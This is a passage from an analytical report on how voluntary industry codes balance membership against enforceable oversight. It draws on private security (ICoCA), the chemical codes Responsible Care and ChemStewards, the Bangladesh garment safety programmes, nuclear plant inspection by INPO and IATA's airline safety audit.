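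In late 2017 ICoCA's staff asked former members why they had left. The board discussed preliminary findings in January 2018, and its minutes mention the complexity of the private security market and, in particular, the dynamics of the maritime industry. Many of the code's signatories had signed around 2011, when Somali piracy was at its height and shipowners were hiring armed guards in large numbers. A maritime company that lost its customers when piracy declined had little use for a code of conduct, even one with light oversight.

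Work on land had shrunk as well. In Afghanistan, one of the industry's largest markets, the number of private security contractors working for the US Defense Department fell by four-fifths, from a peak of 28,686 in 2012 to 5,591 in 2014. The Afghan president had ordered most private security companies to disband and hand over their work to a public force. The decline came just as ICoCA was asking companies to start paying dues.

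The dues were a real expense for a small company. ICoCA budgeted for 572,889 Swiss francs in membership dues in 2018, or about 6,000 francs for each of the 96 companies if they paid all of it. Certification by an outside body cost extra. At the same meeting, the board approved termination letters to companies that had ignored several reminders to pay, so the fall in membership includes some companies that stopped paying.

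The industry's representatives on the board also wanted ICoCA to explain better that its certification process complemented the work of outside certification bodies and did not duplicate it, which suggests that companies suspected they were paying twice for the same thing. Civil society representatives wanted ICoCA to identify and remove barriers to certification, but neither group asked it to drop the requirement.

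Companies were also still applying to join. ICoCA had 26 applications under review that January, equal to more than a quarter of its existing membership. That many applications makes it unlikely that companies were leaving because of the oversight, although applying commits a company to very little.

### Lighter tiers and the recovery

Gilligan's argument for letting reluctant members join on lighter terms fits ICoCA's membership since 2020 reasonably well. In the first quarter of 2024, 13 of ICoCA's 20 applications were for affiliation and four were for certified membership. The *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026) lists six companies that joined in the first quarter of 2026, including three affiliates from Egypt, Ghana and Haiti.

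Without the affiliate class, some of these companies would have stayed outside ICoCA. ICoCA reports that some remain affiliates because they lack the capacity to obtain an ISO certificate or because no client in their market asks for one. These companies now accept monitoring and submit a self-assessment every year, whereas ICoCA would have had no authority over them under its original articles.

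The affiliate class has so far not become a place where companies stay permanently to have the association's name at the lowest price. Twelve companies entered as affiliates in the year to the end of October 2025, but the class shrank slightly, from 73 in January to 70 in November, because some affiliates moved on to certification and others left. Certified membership rose by 19 between January and November, while only 11 companies joined directly as certified members in the whole year, so at least eight must have moved up from a lower class.

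Certification also became easier to obtain. ICoCA had accepted eight certification bodies in 2023 and 15 by June 2025, including one in Cairo that also works in Iraq. Previously, a company in a country with no accepted auditor would have had to bring one in from abroad. More auditors should mean lower costs, so part of the rise in certified companies may not be due to tiers or clients.

When ICoCA introduced transitional membership, it promised to distinguish clearly between the classes so that certified companies' status would not lose value. Its certificates make the distinction, but in its board minutes ICoCA counted "170 Members" in June 2025, although 71 of them were affiliates, not members. A hurried purchasing manager may well miss the distinction too.

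### Government clients

Gabor Rona of Human Rights First, a US advocacy group that took part in founding the code, told IPS at the launch that true success would come when states made participation and compliance a condition of government contracts. The US and British governments had already taken steps toward this. IHRB reported that by October 2014, Switzerland, the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Nations required their security contractors to join ICoCA or otherwise show that they complied with the substance of the code.

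Membership then fell by about a third in a little over three years, which seems to count against the view that client requirements drive membership. The wording of those requirements probably explains much of the decline. A contractor that can show compliance another way does not need to join. The US Defense Department, for example, made PSC.1 a condition of contracts for security work in combat zones, and a company can meet PSC.1 without joining ICoCA. Congress had asked for third-party certification in a 2011 law, but PSC.2, the companion standard on how to assess companies, also allowed them to declare their own compliance or let a customer assess it.

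The effect of a government rule on membership also depends on how the government's money is spread among companies. The US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction identified 310 companies that provided security under US contracts and subcontracts in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, for almost $6 billion. Ten of them received 75% of the payments. A rule that applied only to those ten would have covered most of the spending but added at most ten members. The other 300 shared about $1.5 billion, an average of about $5 million each over the whole period. A government that wants those companies in the code has to apply its rule to subcontractors as well.

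Governments have also been much more willing to write standards into contracts than to drop contractors that break them. Blackwater changed its name twice after Nisour Square and kept winning Defense Department work in Afghanistan. US auditors found that Aegis, a British company, could not show that it had vetted its guards or that they were qualified to use the weapons it gave them. Aegis still won about $1 billion in US government awards in Iraq between 2003 and 2011.

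Part of the explanation is that governments depend on these companies. Few can supply thousands of guards at short notice, and a military commander who dismisses a company in the middle of an operation may have nobody to replace it. Government offices were also slow to share information about bad contractors, and a company could escape its record by merging or changing its name. A tender rule is therefore better at getting companies to join a code than at making them fear losing business afterwards.

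Price competition also works against such rules. The Confederation of European Security Services, an industry body, has claimed that public authorities award 85% to 100% of security contracts on price alone. The confederation represents companies that would like to charge more, so the figure may be too high. But if it is roughly right, a company that pays for certification usually gains nothing from it unless the tender requires it.

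### Requirements that name ICoCA

More recent requirements leave less room for alternatives. In April 2026 ICoCA's staff told the board that growth was "largely driven by tendering requirements", and that clients in markets such as Iraq and Somalia increasingly required ICoCA certification. Some Swiss embassies include it in their contracts. The East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project of TotalEnergies and its partners, requires all its security companies to belong to ICoCA. The staff also estimated that clients account for about 90% of market demand. They gave this estimate in a meeting and did not base it on a survey, and ICoCA, which is partly funded by dues, has an incentive to tell companies that clients want membership.

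The evidence from Iraq is better than the estimate. More ICoCA companies operate there than in any other country, and ICoCA's annual report describes most of the larger companies in Iraq as members. Many applicants there apply directly for certification, skipping the less demanding classes. That makes sense if tenders require a certificate. A company that only wanted an association's logo could become an affiliate sooner and with fewer requirements.

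Demand for certification also seems to matter to companies in other countries. Affiliates that see no such demand in their market tend to remain affiliates. In Uganda, the expectation that certification may become mandatory has influenced some companies' plans to move up.

Client requirements therefore explain the growth in certified companies better than the tiers do, although the tiers better explain why 70 uncertified companies are members. The two probably helped each other. A client in a new market can hardly require certification if no local company has it, just as large retailers could not commit to certified fish until there was enough of it. Affiliation and transitional membership give local companies time to prepare, and clients can require certification in their tenders once several are ready. No comparable security code has tried either approach without the other, so the size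 of each effect remains uncertain.

Tenders are not the only reason companies join. ICoCA's staff credited diplomacy and contact with civil society groups for some of the membership's geographical spread, and said that some companies join because they agree with the association's aims. In Egypt, where hundreds of companies offer security services, ICoCA tells foreign companies and embassies that membership can help them choose among local suppliers. Membership then serves more as a mark of reputation than as a requirement, and it can be useful before any client makes it mandatory.

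Clients' commitments vary as much as security companies' do. Representatives of the United Nations, General Electric and Philip Morris International told the 2019 assembly that their procurement policies favoured ICoCA members. Such a preference gives a security company some reason to join, but a company that bids low enough can still win a contract without joining. In 2025 board members worried about clients that looked only at cost.

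Some large clients have meanwhile become observers of ICoCA, a status open to organisations that support its purpose. ICoCA had 82 observers in November 2025, including clients, certification bodies, academics and campaign groups. An observer has to submit a statement of support but does not have to require its own guards to belong to ICoCA. In April 2026 the board discussed whether to ask applicants for firmer evidence, such as a reference to ICoCA in their procurement documents. The association thus has the same problem with clients that it once had with the code's signatories, because a buyer can submit a statement of support while committing to very little.

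Clients' requirements also affect which tier benefits. ICoCA (2021) argued that clients could be assured of proper human rights checks on their security providers only if they insisted on "Membership or Affiliation". An affiliate can meet that requirement without an audit by a certification body. Clients that want certified guards have to require certification in the tender, as some in Iraq and Somalia now do.

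Even when a client's tender requires a certificate and the winning bidder holds one, some of the guards may come from a subcontractor that belongs to no code. Large certified companies sometimes hand part of a contract to smaller firms, and in April 2026 ICoCA's staff named closer oversight of these arrangements among their priorities.

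## What happens when firms can move to a code with lighter oversight?

A firm that dislikes a code's checks can leave, and sometimes it can join another code instead. A rival code that offers a similar reputation at a lower cost could attract even firms that would have accepted audits. In 2005 an association of mostly small US chemical makers dropped Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, and moved nearly all its members to its own programme. After 2013 clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh could choose between a binding agreement with unions and a programme run by companies, and far more chose the binding agreement.

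### Certification under Responsible Care

The American Chemistry Council (ACC), an association of large producers, runs Responsible Care in the United States. In 2002 its board made third-party certification mandatory for members. Phillips, who managed the programme for the ACC, explained the decision in Quality Digest. In 1988, 87% of the code's requirements went beyond the law, but by 2002 regulation had caught up and only 25% did. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The ACC already had a voluntary peer review, but up to 40% of its members had never taken part.

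The proposal divided the membership, though a majority supported it. Some feared that paperwork would replace ethics, and others argued that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance. The changes would also be expensive, and the industry was in a downturn. The ACC would be the first of the 52 national associations that run Responsible Care to require such certification.

Under the new rules, outside auditors had to certify each company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities. The certificates last three years. Companies also had to report performance figures, and the ACC posted each company's figures online. A company could choose between the ACC's own management system and RC14001, which adds 27 requirements to ISO 14001. RC14001 suited companies whose customers already wanted ISO 14001, because one audit covered both.

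The best available guide to the cost is Potoski and Prakash's range for ISO 14001, $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. For a company with one plant, that is 0.1% to over 0.4% of a year's sales if it sells $25 million a year, and 0.5% to over 2% if it sells $5 million.

### Why SOCMA left

The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) represents companies that make specialty chemicals in batches, often to order. It had licensed Responsible Care from the ACC for 15 years and required its members to follow it. Its members were also about to face certification. EPA expected them to adopt it from 2004, according to its industry profile *Specialty-Batch Chemicals*, while Basta (2004), in *Caring about responsible care*, gave the start of 2005 as the date for the revised programme. SOCMA announced in September 2005 that it was leaving Responsible Care. The timing makes it look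 as if its members wanted to avoid audits.

SOCMA's president, Joseph Acker, gave a different explanation, calling Responsible Care a "one-size-fits-all approach" designed for large manufacturers, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* (2006). About half of SOCMA's roughly 280 members had sales below $25 million and fewer than 100 employees. Around 40% of these small companies had no environment, health and safety manager. At the rest, turnover in that job was about 25%.

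By these figures, about 56 companies had nobody in charge of the work that an auditor would examine. Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* (2005) reported that Acker expected 40 to 50 companies to start in the lowest tier of the new programme. That is close enough to 56 to suggest that SOCMA designed the tier for roughly these companies.

Acker also denied that money was the reason, on the grounds that SOCMA paid the ACC no fees for Responsible Care. That doesn't show what certification would have cost SOCMA's members, and he also spoke of balancing improvement against "the realities of competing and winning in the global economy". But the auditor's fee was probably not the main problem. Isochem, a SOCMA member with 93 employees and sales of about $25 million, had spent over $750,000 on security since September 2001, according to *Testimony of Matthew Barmasse* (Barmasse, 2005).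 That is at least seven times the $100,000 in Potoski and Prakash's range. A company can find money for one audit more easily than it can find someone to write and maintain the documents the auditor wants to see.

SOCMA's members had already accepted some outside checks. Responsible Care's security code required them to assess their plants' vulnerabilities, make improvements and have a third party verify the work. They had completed these steps by June 2005, three months before SOCMA announced it was leaving the program.

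SOCMA started work on an alternative soon after the ACC's vote. According to SOCMA's *ChemStewards® White Paper* (2026), it began developing a management system in 2003 and settled on tiers in 2004. So certification probably prompted the departure, even if members objected to the amount of work and not to having an auditor.

### How ChemStewards differed

SOCMA's new programme, ChemStewards, began in January 2006. Every member had to take part but could choose its tier. Tier 1 covered the basics, such as legal requirements, training, risk assessment and accident investigation. Tier 2 added demands on documentation, audits and record-keeping. Tier 3 was for companies that already had a management system verified by a third party, for example under ISO 14001. Acker expected most companies to be in Tier 2 and only a few in Tier 3.

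All members had to report their toxic releases, their rate of workplace injuries and illnesses, and the number of process safety incidents. Companies in Tiers 1 and 2 then went through three steps:

- By the end of 2006, they answered an online questionnaire about their own management system, with yes-or-no questions.
- By the end of 2007, an outside verifier reviewed their written policies and procedures.
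- By the end of 2008, an outside verifier visited the site.

The cycle then repeated every three years. SOCMA modelled it on the chemical distributors' scheme.

On paper, even a Tier 1 company had to face an outside auditor. This suggests that the companies were not simply trying to escape oversight, since they could have written a code that required no auditors.

SOCMA's checks were still lighter in some ways. Its members had until the end of 2008 for their first site audit, while the ACC expected auditors to have certified about 300 facilities by the end of 2007. The ACC had also arranged for outside bodies to oversee and accredit its auditors, whereas SOCMA approves its own. SOCMA could therefore favour lenient auditors, although there is no evidence that it did. Its audits are also short, taking one day for the documents and one or two days on site every three years, according to its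 web page in 2025.

It is less clear whether SOCMA publishes its members' results. According to EPA's *Specialty-Batch Chemicals* (2006), SOCMA planned to put their figures on energy and toxic releases online in 2006. On its 2025 web page, SOCMA said of the performance metrics that "Data is not shared", but the 2026 white paper lists public reporting of them as a key feature. SOCMA may publish totals and keep each company's figures private. If so, a buyer could compare the results of two ACC members but not those of two ChemStewards companies.

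### How many firms moved, and what became of the programme

About two dozen companies belonged to both associations, and SOCMA let them stay with Responsible Care. The ACC had a little over 120 members in 2006. Counting only these two associations, the number of companies in Responsible Care fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 376 to about 120.

Coverage hardly changed, because the ACC's members had about 90% of US chemical production capacity and the firms that left can have had no more than the other 10%. But capacity is a poor measure of danger. Isochem mainly makes phosgene, a poisonous gas used as a weapon in the First World War, and chemicals derived from it. A small plant like that may need auditing more than a much larger one that makes something harmless.

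The departure did not start a wider collapse. The American Chemistry Council (ACC) now counts more than 250 companies practising Responsible Care in the United States, all of them audited. That total may include partner firms outside the ACC, so it does not show that membership has doubled since 2006. Auditors examine nearly 1,200 of ACC members' facilities, according to the ACC's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

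ChemStewards, a lighter programme, does not seem to have grown much or attracted many new firms. SOCMA had 274 members when the programme began, and about 120 companies took part around its tenth anniversary, according to the interview *Being a Better Corporate Citizen While Improving Your Company's Bottom Line*. Part of the gap arises because the programme was by then mandatory only for members that made or handled synthetic and organic chemicals, while in 2005 Acker had described it as compulsory for every member. Mergers and resignations from SOCMA may explain some of the rest.

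J. Holland Jordan, who ran ChemStewards, said in the interview that a few companies had refused to meet their obligations and lost their SOCMA membership. He put compliance at 99% over the previous three years and said other companies liked to buy from participants. Nation Ford Chemical, a small member quoted on SOCMA's website, said the outside audits made the system more believable to customers. SOCMA chose which testimonials to print, but this one is about a company that started in Tier 1 and wanted to be audited.

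Oversight of the lowest tier became much lighter over time. By 2025, SOCMA's own programme team reviewed Tier 1 facilities' documents, rather than an outside auditor. SOCMA also helped the facilities with an on-site gap analysis in the third year. Facilities could repeat this cycle until they were ready to move up, with no deadline.

In 2026 SOCMA replaced the tiers with what it calls pathways. Facilities on the certification pathway follow the old three-year cycle and get an outside audit. Those on the equivalency pathway can use a certificate from another system, including Responsible Care. The engagement pathway offers tools, guidance and contact with other companies, but no certification.

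| | Responsible Care after the 2002 reform | ChemStewards in 2006 | ChemStewards in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One | Three tiers, chosen by the company | Three pathways |
| Who needs an outside audit | Every member | Every member | Only certified facilities |
| Who approves the auditors | Outside accreditation bodies | SOCMA | SOCMA |
| Length of the cycle | Three years | Three years | Three years |

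My answer depends on the year. In 2006 ChemStewards was mostly a better fit for small firms, with somewhat weaker checks. In 2026 its lightest option involves no independent check at all. That option resembles ICoCA affiliation, but without ICoCA's monitoring. SOCMA has not published how many companies use each pathway. Thirteen companies joined the association in early 2026, but seven were service providers, according to SOCMA (2026), and the other six may have chosen any pathway.

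### Two codes for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within three months, brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh could choose between two safety programmes.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between brands and unions. About 200 brands and retailers eventually signed it, including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was an organisation of mostly North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, and never had more than about 30 members. The Accord covered roughly 1,600 factories and the Alliance well under 1,000. Some factories supplied brands in both.

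The main difference was that unions could take a brand to binding arbitration under the Accord but not under the Alliance. An Accord union first brought its complaint to a steering committee, on which companies and unions had equal numbers of seats and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result. In 2016 the unions brought two arbitration cases, alleging that brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. Alliance members did have obligations to their own organisation, such as paying fees.

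The two programmes treated factories much more alike. Both sent engineers to inspect fire safety, wiring and structure against similar technical standards, published the results, and required their brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The Accord's inspectors found more than 100,000 hazards. By the end of 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the problems found in its first inspections, and the Alliance reported 93% for its own factories.

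These figures suggest that a code can be lenient towards its members and strict towards their suppliers. For a factory owner, losing Walmart as a customer was serious whether or not a union could sue Walmart. The figures don't show that the arbitration clause was useless, because the programmes reported on different factories and the Accord's existence probably pressed the Alliance to keep up.

#### Why most brands took the binding agreement

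European brands had to deal with unions and campaigners who had already agreed on what they wanted. The unions had negotiated a similar agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse, so a text was nearly ready while the death toll was still in the news. Campaigners could ask every brand whether it had signed. After H&M signed in May 2013, its competitors found it harder to refuse, and dozens of brands followed within days.

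Brands also shared suppliers. One factory might sew for ten brands, and its owner was unlikely to replace the wiring at the request of a customer with 5% of the orders. If most of the customers belonged to one programme, they could pay for a single inspection and jointly threaten to leave. Each new signatory therefore made the Accord more useful to the others, and a European brand that joined the Alliance instead would have given up much of this benefit.

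North American companies were more worried about lawsuits. Gap asked for changes to the arbitration terms before it would sign, and US retailers argued that the agreement would expose them to unlimited liability. American courts allow large class actions, and a losing plaintiff usually does not have to pay the defendant's legal costs. The same clause could therefore look more expensive to an American company than to a Swedish one. Critics replied that the Accord limited arbitration to its own parties, so it gave shoppers and workers no new right to sue. The retailers may have overestimated the risk, but they would still have based their decisions on the risk they expected.

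Unions and campaigners also had less influence over most American retailers. Where pressure was stronger, some American companies signed the Accord, including PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. Several US universities required companies that made clothing with their logos in Bangladesh to join the Accord. Because these clients specified the stricter code, companies could not meet the requirement by joining the Alliance instead.

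The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. A council of manufacturers, brands and unions took over the Accord's inspections in Bangladesh in 2020. The brands' legal commitments continued in the International Accord of 2021, which the parties renewed in 2023 and extended to Pakistan. It still provides for binding arbitration, and well over 100 brands have signed.

### When a rival drains a stricter code

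The earlier example of 100 firms, with compliance costs of 1 to 100, can show why the two cases differ. Joining the audited code costs a firm its compliance cost plus 5 and brings a benefit of 30, so 25 firms join. Now suppose a rival code requires half as much improvement and charges 2 for a lighter check. A firm with a compliance cost of 40 would pay 45 under the audited code and 22 under the rival. Each firm picks the code that leaves it better off, and stays with the audited code if the two are equal.

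| What buyers do | Benefit of strict code | Benefit of rival | Firms in strict code | Firms in rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the codes apart | 30 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Treat them as equal | 30 | 30 | 0 | 56 |
| Insist on the strict code | 80 | 20 | 75 | 0 |

When buyers can tell the codes apart, the rival takes 11 firms from the strict code and attracts another 11 that belonged to neither. If harm is proportional to compliance cost, as before, and the rival removes half of each member's harm, the two codes together remove 7.6% of the industry's harm, up from 6.4% under the strict code alone. So a rival can take almost half of a code's members and still leave the public slightly better off. It is hard to know whether ChemStewards had this effect, because the SOCMA firms that joined it had already belonged to Responsible Care.

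If buyers treat the two codes as equal, the strict code loses all its members. The rival's 56 members then remove even more harm, 15.8%, but this may not last, because buyers are paying the full price for half the improvement. If buyers notice, the rival's benefit drops and some firms have a reason to return to the strict code. If the rival quietly weakens its checks first, buyers may end up paying for very little improvement.

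When customers insist on the stricter code, no firms join the one with lighter oversight. In Bangladesh, many North American retailers' customers did not care which programme the retailers joined, so the stricter Accord gave those retailers no advantage with customers. They joined the Alliance instead, while most European brands stayed with the Accord.

In the model, every firm decides for itself. The clothing brands did so, but SOCMA decided for its members, and a company that preferred Responsible Care would have had to arrange it separately. An ACC member that disliked audits could escape them only by leaving the ACC and giving up the association's lobbying. A trade association can therefore keep reluctant firms in a strict code, but it can also move more than 200 firms out in one decision.

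Who controls the rules still matters after a firm has moved. A working group of SOCMA members and outside consultants wrote the 2026 revision, and a SOCMA committee approved it. No union, customer or neighbour of a chemical plant could vote to block the uncertified pathway. Brands in the Accord, by contrast, could not drop arbitration without the unions' consent, although any brand could refuse to sign the next agreement when the current one expired.

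## How have nuclear operators and airlines combined wide membership with strict inspection?

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects the plants and grades them. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, lost 21 of about 250 members when it made a safety audit compulsory, but has since grown well beyond its earlier size. These two organizations are the strongest apparent exceptions to the trade-off between wide membership and enforceable oversight. In both industries, though, insurers, business partners and governments supplied much of the pressure to accept inspection.

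### Why utilities agreed to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a review by Congress's auditors. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

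In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO, Joseph Rees reports that officials remembered the nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident as fragmented, with each utility an "island unto itself". The accident persuaded utilities that one badly run plant could ruin public support for all the others. Rees argues that they united partly to protect themselves from the utilities among them that ran unsafe plants.

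The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also tied reactor owners together financially by making them all contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any of their plants. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers, but that they realized it only after Three Mile Island. If so, the shared risk was not enough to make them inspect one another until an accident showed them how large it was.

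### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

INPO visits each plant about every two years, according to its own account in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Visits alternate between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a shorter one by a basic team of four, which grows if the plant is doing badly. The full reviews include operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection, and the inspectors watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO staff track each plant's performance data.

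Many of INPO's inspectors work at other plants. INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These visitors know the work and can take good ideas home. They also have a reason to be strict, because an accident at the plant they visit could hurt their own employer. But they may hesitate to criticise colleagues who could inspect them next year.

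INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and reports the result to the utility's chief executive. As of 2010, its president also met privately with all 26 utility chief executives once a year and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A grade of 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

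Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this private criticism and the involvement of chief executives rather than to costly penalties or public embarrassment. But a bad grade does cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-owned insurer, receives INPO's evaluations and charges the best plants lower premiums. NEIL covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing the electricity it would have produced.

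NEIL also requires plant operators to remain active in INPO or show how they would obtain equivalent oversight. As of 2010, no operator had tried the second option. An operator that left INPO would have to assemble its own team of independent inspectors, whereas a security company could satisfy some clients with another certificate instead of joining ICoCA.

Inspection is expensive. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, so its 22 members would pay $5 million each on average if their dues covered all of it. But in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An average member would recover its dues if INPO's advice prevented one such shutdown every two years. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90%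 by the late 2000s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of that improvement, since regulation changed and operators gained experience over the same period. Still, operators receive much of the benefit of running their plants better, whereas a chemical company that reduces its pollution mostly benefits its neighbours.

If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It also commits to ensuring that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a utility has failed to report.

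### Peach Bottom

The industry saw INPO's power in the 1980s at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. A study in December 1985 identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the utility's chairman, John Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low" and that poor radiation controls might spread contamination beyond the site.

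The plant's problems continued despite the warnings. On 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO began complaining, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the utility would run them safely. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists inattentive control-room operators among the reasons.

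The utility now had to convince the NRC that it could restart the plant safely. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the utility's recovery plan as seriously flawed. On 11 January 1988 Pate sent another letter, this time about "serious performance problems". Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC for the utility and maintained that it raised no new substantive issues.

Everett was still Philadelphia Electric Company's chairman and chief executive on 12 February 1988, the date of its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, in which he personally promised to support the changes. Joseph Paquette held both posts by the time of a later NRC briefing on the restart. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and other utilities concluded that INPO could end careers.

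INPO's inspections and letters had failed to bring about enough change while the plant was running. After the NRC's order stopped the plant from producing electricity, INPO's criticism made it hard for the same managers to argue that they should restart it. The NRC might have insisted on new managers anyway, so INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. But INPO had years of detailed evidence about how the company was run, which an inspector checking compliance with particular rules might not have collected.

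### What secrecy costs the public

INPO does not publish its plant evaluations, and members may not distribute them outside their own organisations. NRC inspectors can read the evaluations, and since August 1990 the NRC has told them to do so, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports. Under the rules GAO described in 1991, the inspectors could not keep or copy the reports or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

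INPO defends keeping its reports confidential by arguing that people speak more openly in private, and that if the reports were public, utilities would protect their reputations and settle for meeting the legal minimum. This is plausible, because inspectors depend on what employees tell them, and the public could mistake a failure to reach INPO's higher standards for a breach of the law. But INPO benefits from this argument and has never tested it by publishing a set of evaluations.

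GAO found that secrecy had also reduced the information the NRC gave to the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices of possible safety problems a year. Over two years, it decided not to issue about 12 others, or about 6% of the notices it would otherwise have issued, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the 12 would have covered relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. INPO told operators elsewhere about the problem, but people living near their plants did not learn that it might affect them. Utilities' reports on individual events were still public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject.

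At the time, NEIL, which insured utilities against their own losses, received INPO's evaluations. The insurers that covered utilities' liability to other people did not, so they had less information about each plant.

Outsiders also have trouble judging INPO itself. It aims by 2030 to halve "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 INPO wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the hardest reductions are still to come, but nobody outside the industry can check without the figures for each plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also asked whether an inspector that the industry pays can be impartial.

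### How IATA made its audit compulsory

IATA launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003 as a voluntary programme. At least five auditors from outside firms accredited by IATA spend five days at an airline and check it against more than 900 standards, covering areas such as flight operations, maintenance and cargo. An airline that corrects all the faults they find joins a public registry for two years, then needs another audit.

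In 2006 IATA's annual general meeting made the audit a condition of membership and set three deadlines. An airline that missed one would lose its membership 90 days later. The departures from membership below come from IATA (2009).

| Deadline | What members had to do | Removed | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 | Sign a contract for an audit | 6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2007 | Complete the audit | 3 | 3 |
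| 31 December 2008 | Correct all faults and join the registry | 1 | 8 |

In early 2007 IATA had 250 members, 117 of which had not yet been audited, according to Sobie, an aviation journalist. By April 2009 it had 224, all on the registry. The audit accounts for 21 departures, or about 8% of the 250. Mergers, failures and other resignations presumably explain the rest of the net loss, and new members would have offset some of the departures.

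IATA lost little coverage when 21 airlines left. The remaining 224 carried 93% of scheduled international traffic, so those that left carried at most 7%. IATA's director general, Giovanni Bisignani, called the first six to leave "very small airlines you've probably never heard of". Aviation Week's *Twenty-One Carriers Lose Membership Due To Safety Audit, IATA Says* identifies the last to leave as Aeropostal, a Venezuelan airline.

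Membership later recovered, although IATA did not relax the condition. By 2025 it had about 350 member airlines, over 50% more than in 2009. IATA (2026) still accepts applications only from airlines with a valid IOSA registration, and existing members must keep theirs.

IATA made the audit easier to accept by spending $3 million on training and trial audits that helped 180 airlines prepare. In 2009 it planned to spend another $8 million to pay for its members' audits, or about $71,000 per audit if half the members were due for one that year. This largely removed the audit fee from the cost of membership, though members still had to pay for any improvements the auditors demanded.

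IOSA also replaced separate audits between airlines that sell seats on one another's flights under code-share agreements. With the audited airline's permission, a partner could now read its IOSA results instead of doing its own audit. IATA estimated that this had avoided almost 1,200 duplicate audits and saved $71 million, or about $59,000 each. IATA was promoting its own programme, but even a much smaller saving would mean that some airlines spent less on audits after the rule than before it. The US chemical distributors had accepted a common audit for much the same reason.

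### What the accident rates can show

IATA credited IOSA as one reason its members had fewer serious accidents than the industry as a whole. In 2008, members lost 0.52 aircraft per million flights, against 0.81 for all airlines. But members were already safer before the first IOSA deadline. According to IATA (2006), the rates for 2005 were 0.35 for members and 0.76 for all airlines.

The industry-wide rate includes IATA's own members, so it understates the difference between members and other airlines. Suppose that members made 60% of all flights in both years. The rate for the other airlines, *n*, then follows from:

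overall rate = 0.6 × members' rate + 0.4 × *n*

By this calculation, non-members had an accident rate of about 1.38 in 2005, before the deadlines, which was 3.9 times the members' rate. In 2008 their rate was about 1.25, or 2.4 times the members' rate. On these figures, the gap narrowed while IATA was making the audit compulsory.

Chance could easily explain the higher accident rate among members in 2008, so the rise does not mean that the audit made flying more dangerous. Serious accidents are so rare that a few can change the rate for a year. If members made 20 million flights each year, their rates would correspond to seven accidents in 2005 and about ten in 2008. Many members had also had a voluntary audit by 2005, so the rate for that year is not a true pre-audit baseline.

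The comparison also groups airlines by IATA membership rather than by whether they had been audited. In April 2009, 84 of the 308 airlines on the registry did not belong to IATA, so the non-members included many audited airlines. And when an airline that could not pass the audit left IATA, the members' average could improve without any airline becoming safer.

A better test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit and compare them, over the same years, with similar airlines that had not yet had one. It would need many years of data and have to account for where the airlines fly, since their safety also depends on airports, air traffic control and regulators. IATA's yearly averages show that membership was a rough sign of a safer airline, which may be useful to a passenger, but they can't separate the audit's effect from other influences.

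### The conditions that kept members in

Four conditions could explain why so many firms accepted strict inspection. Not all of them applied to both industries, and some arose only after inspection had begun.

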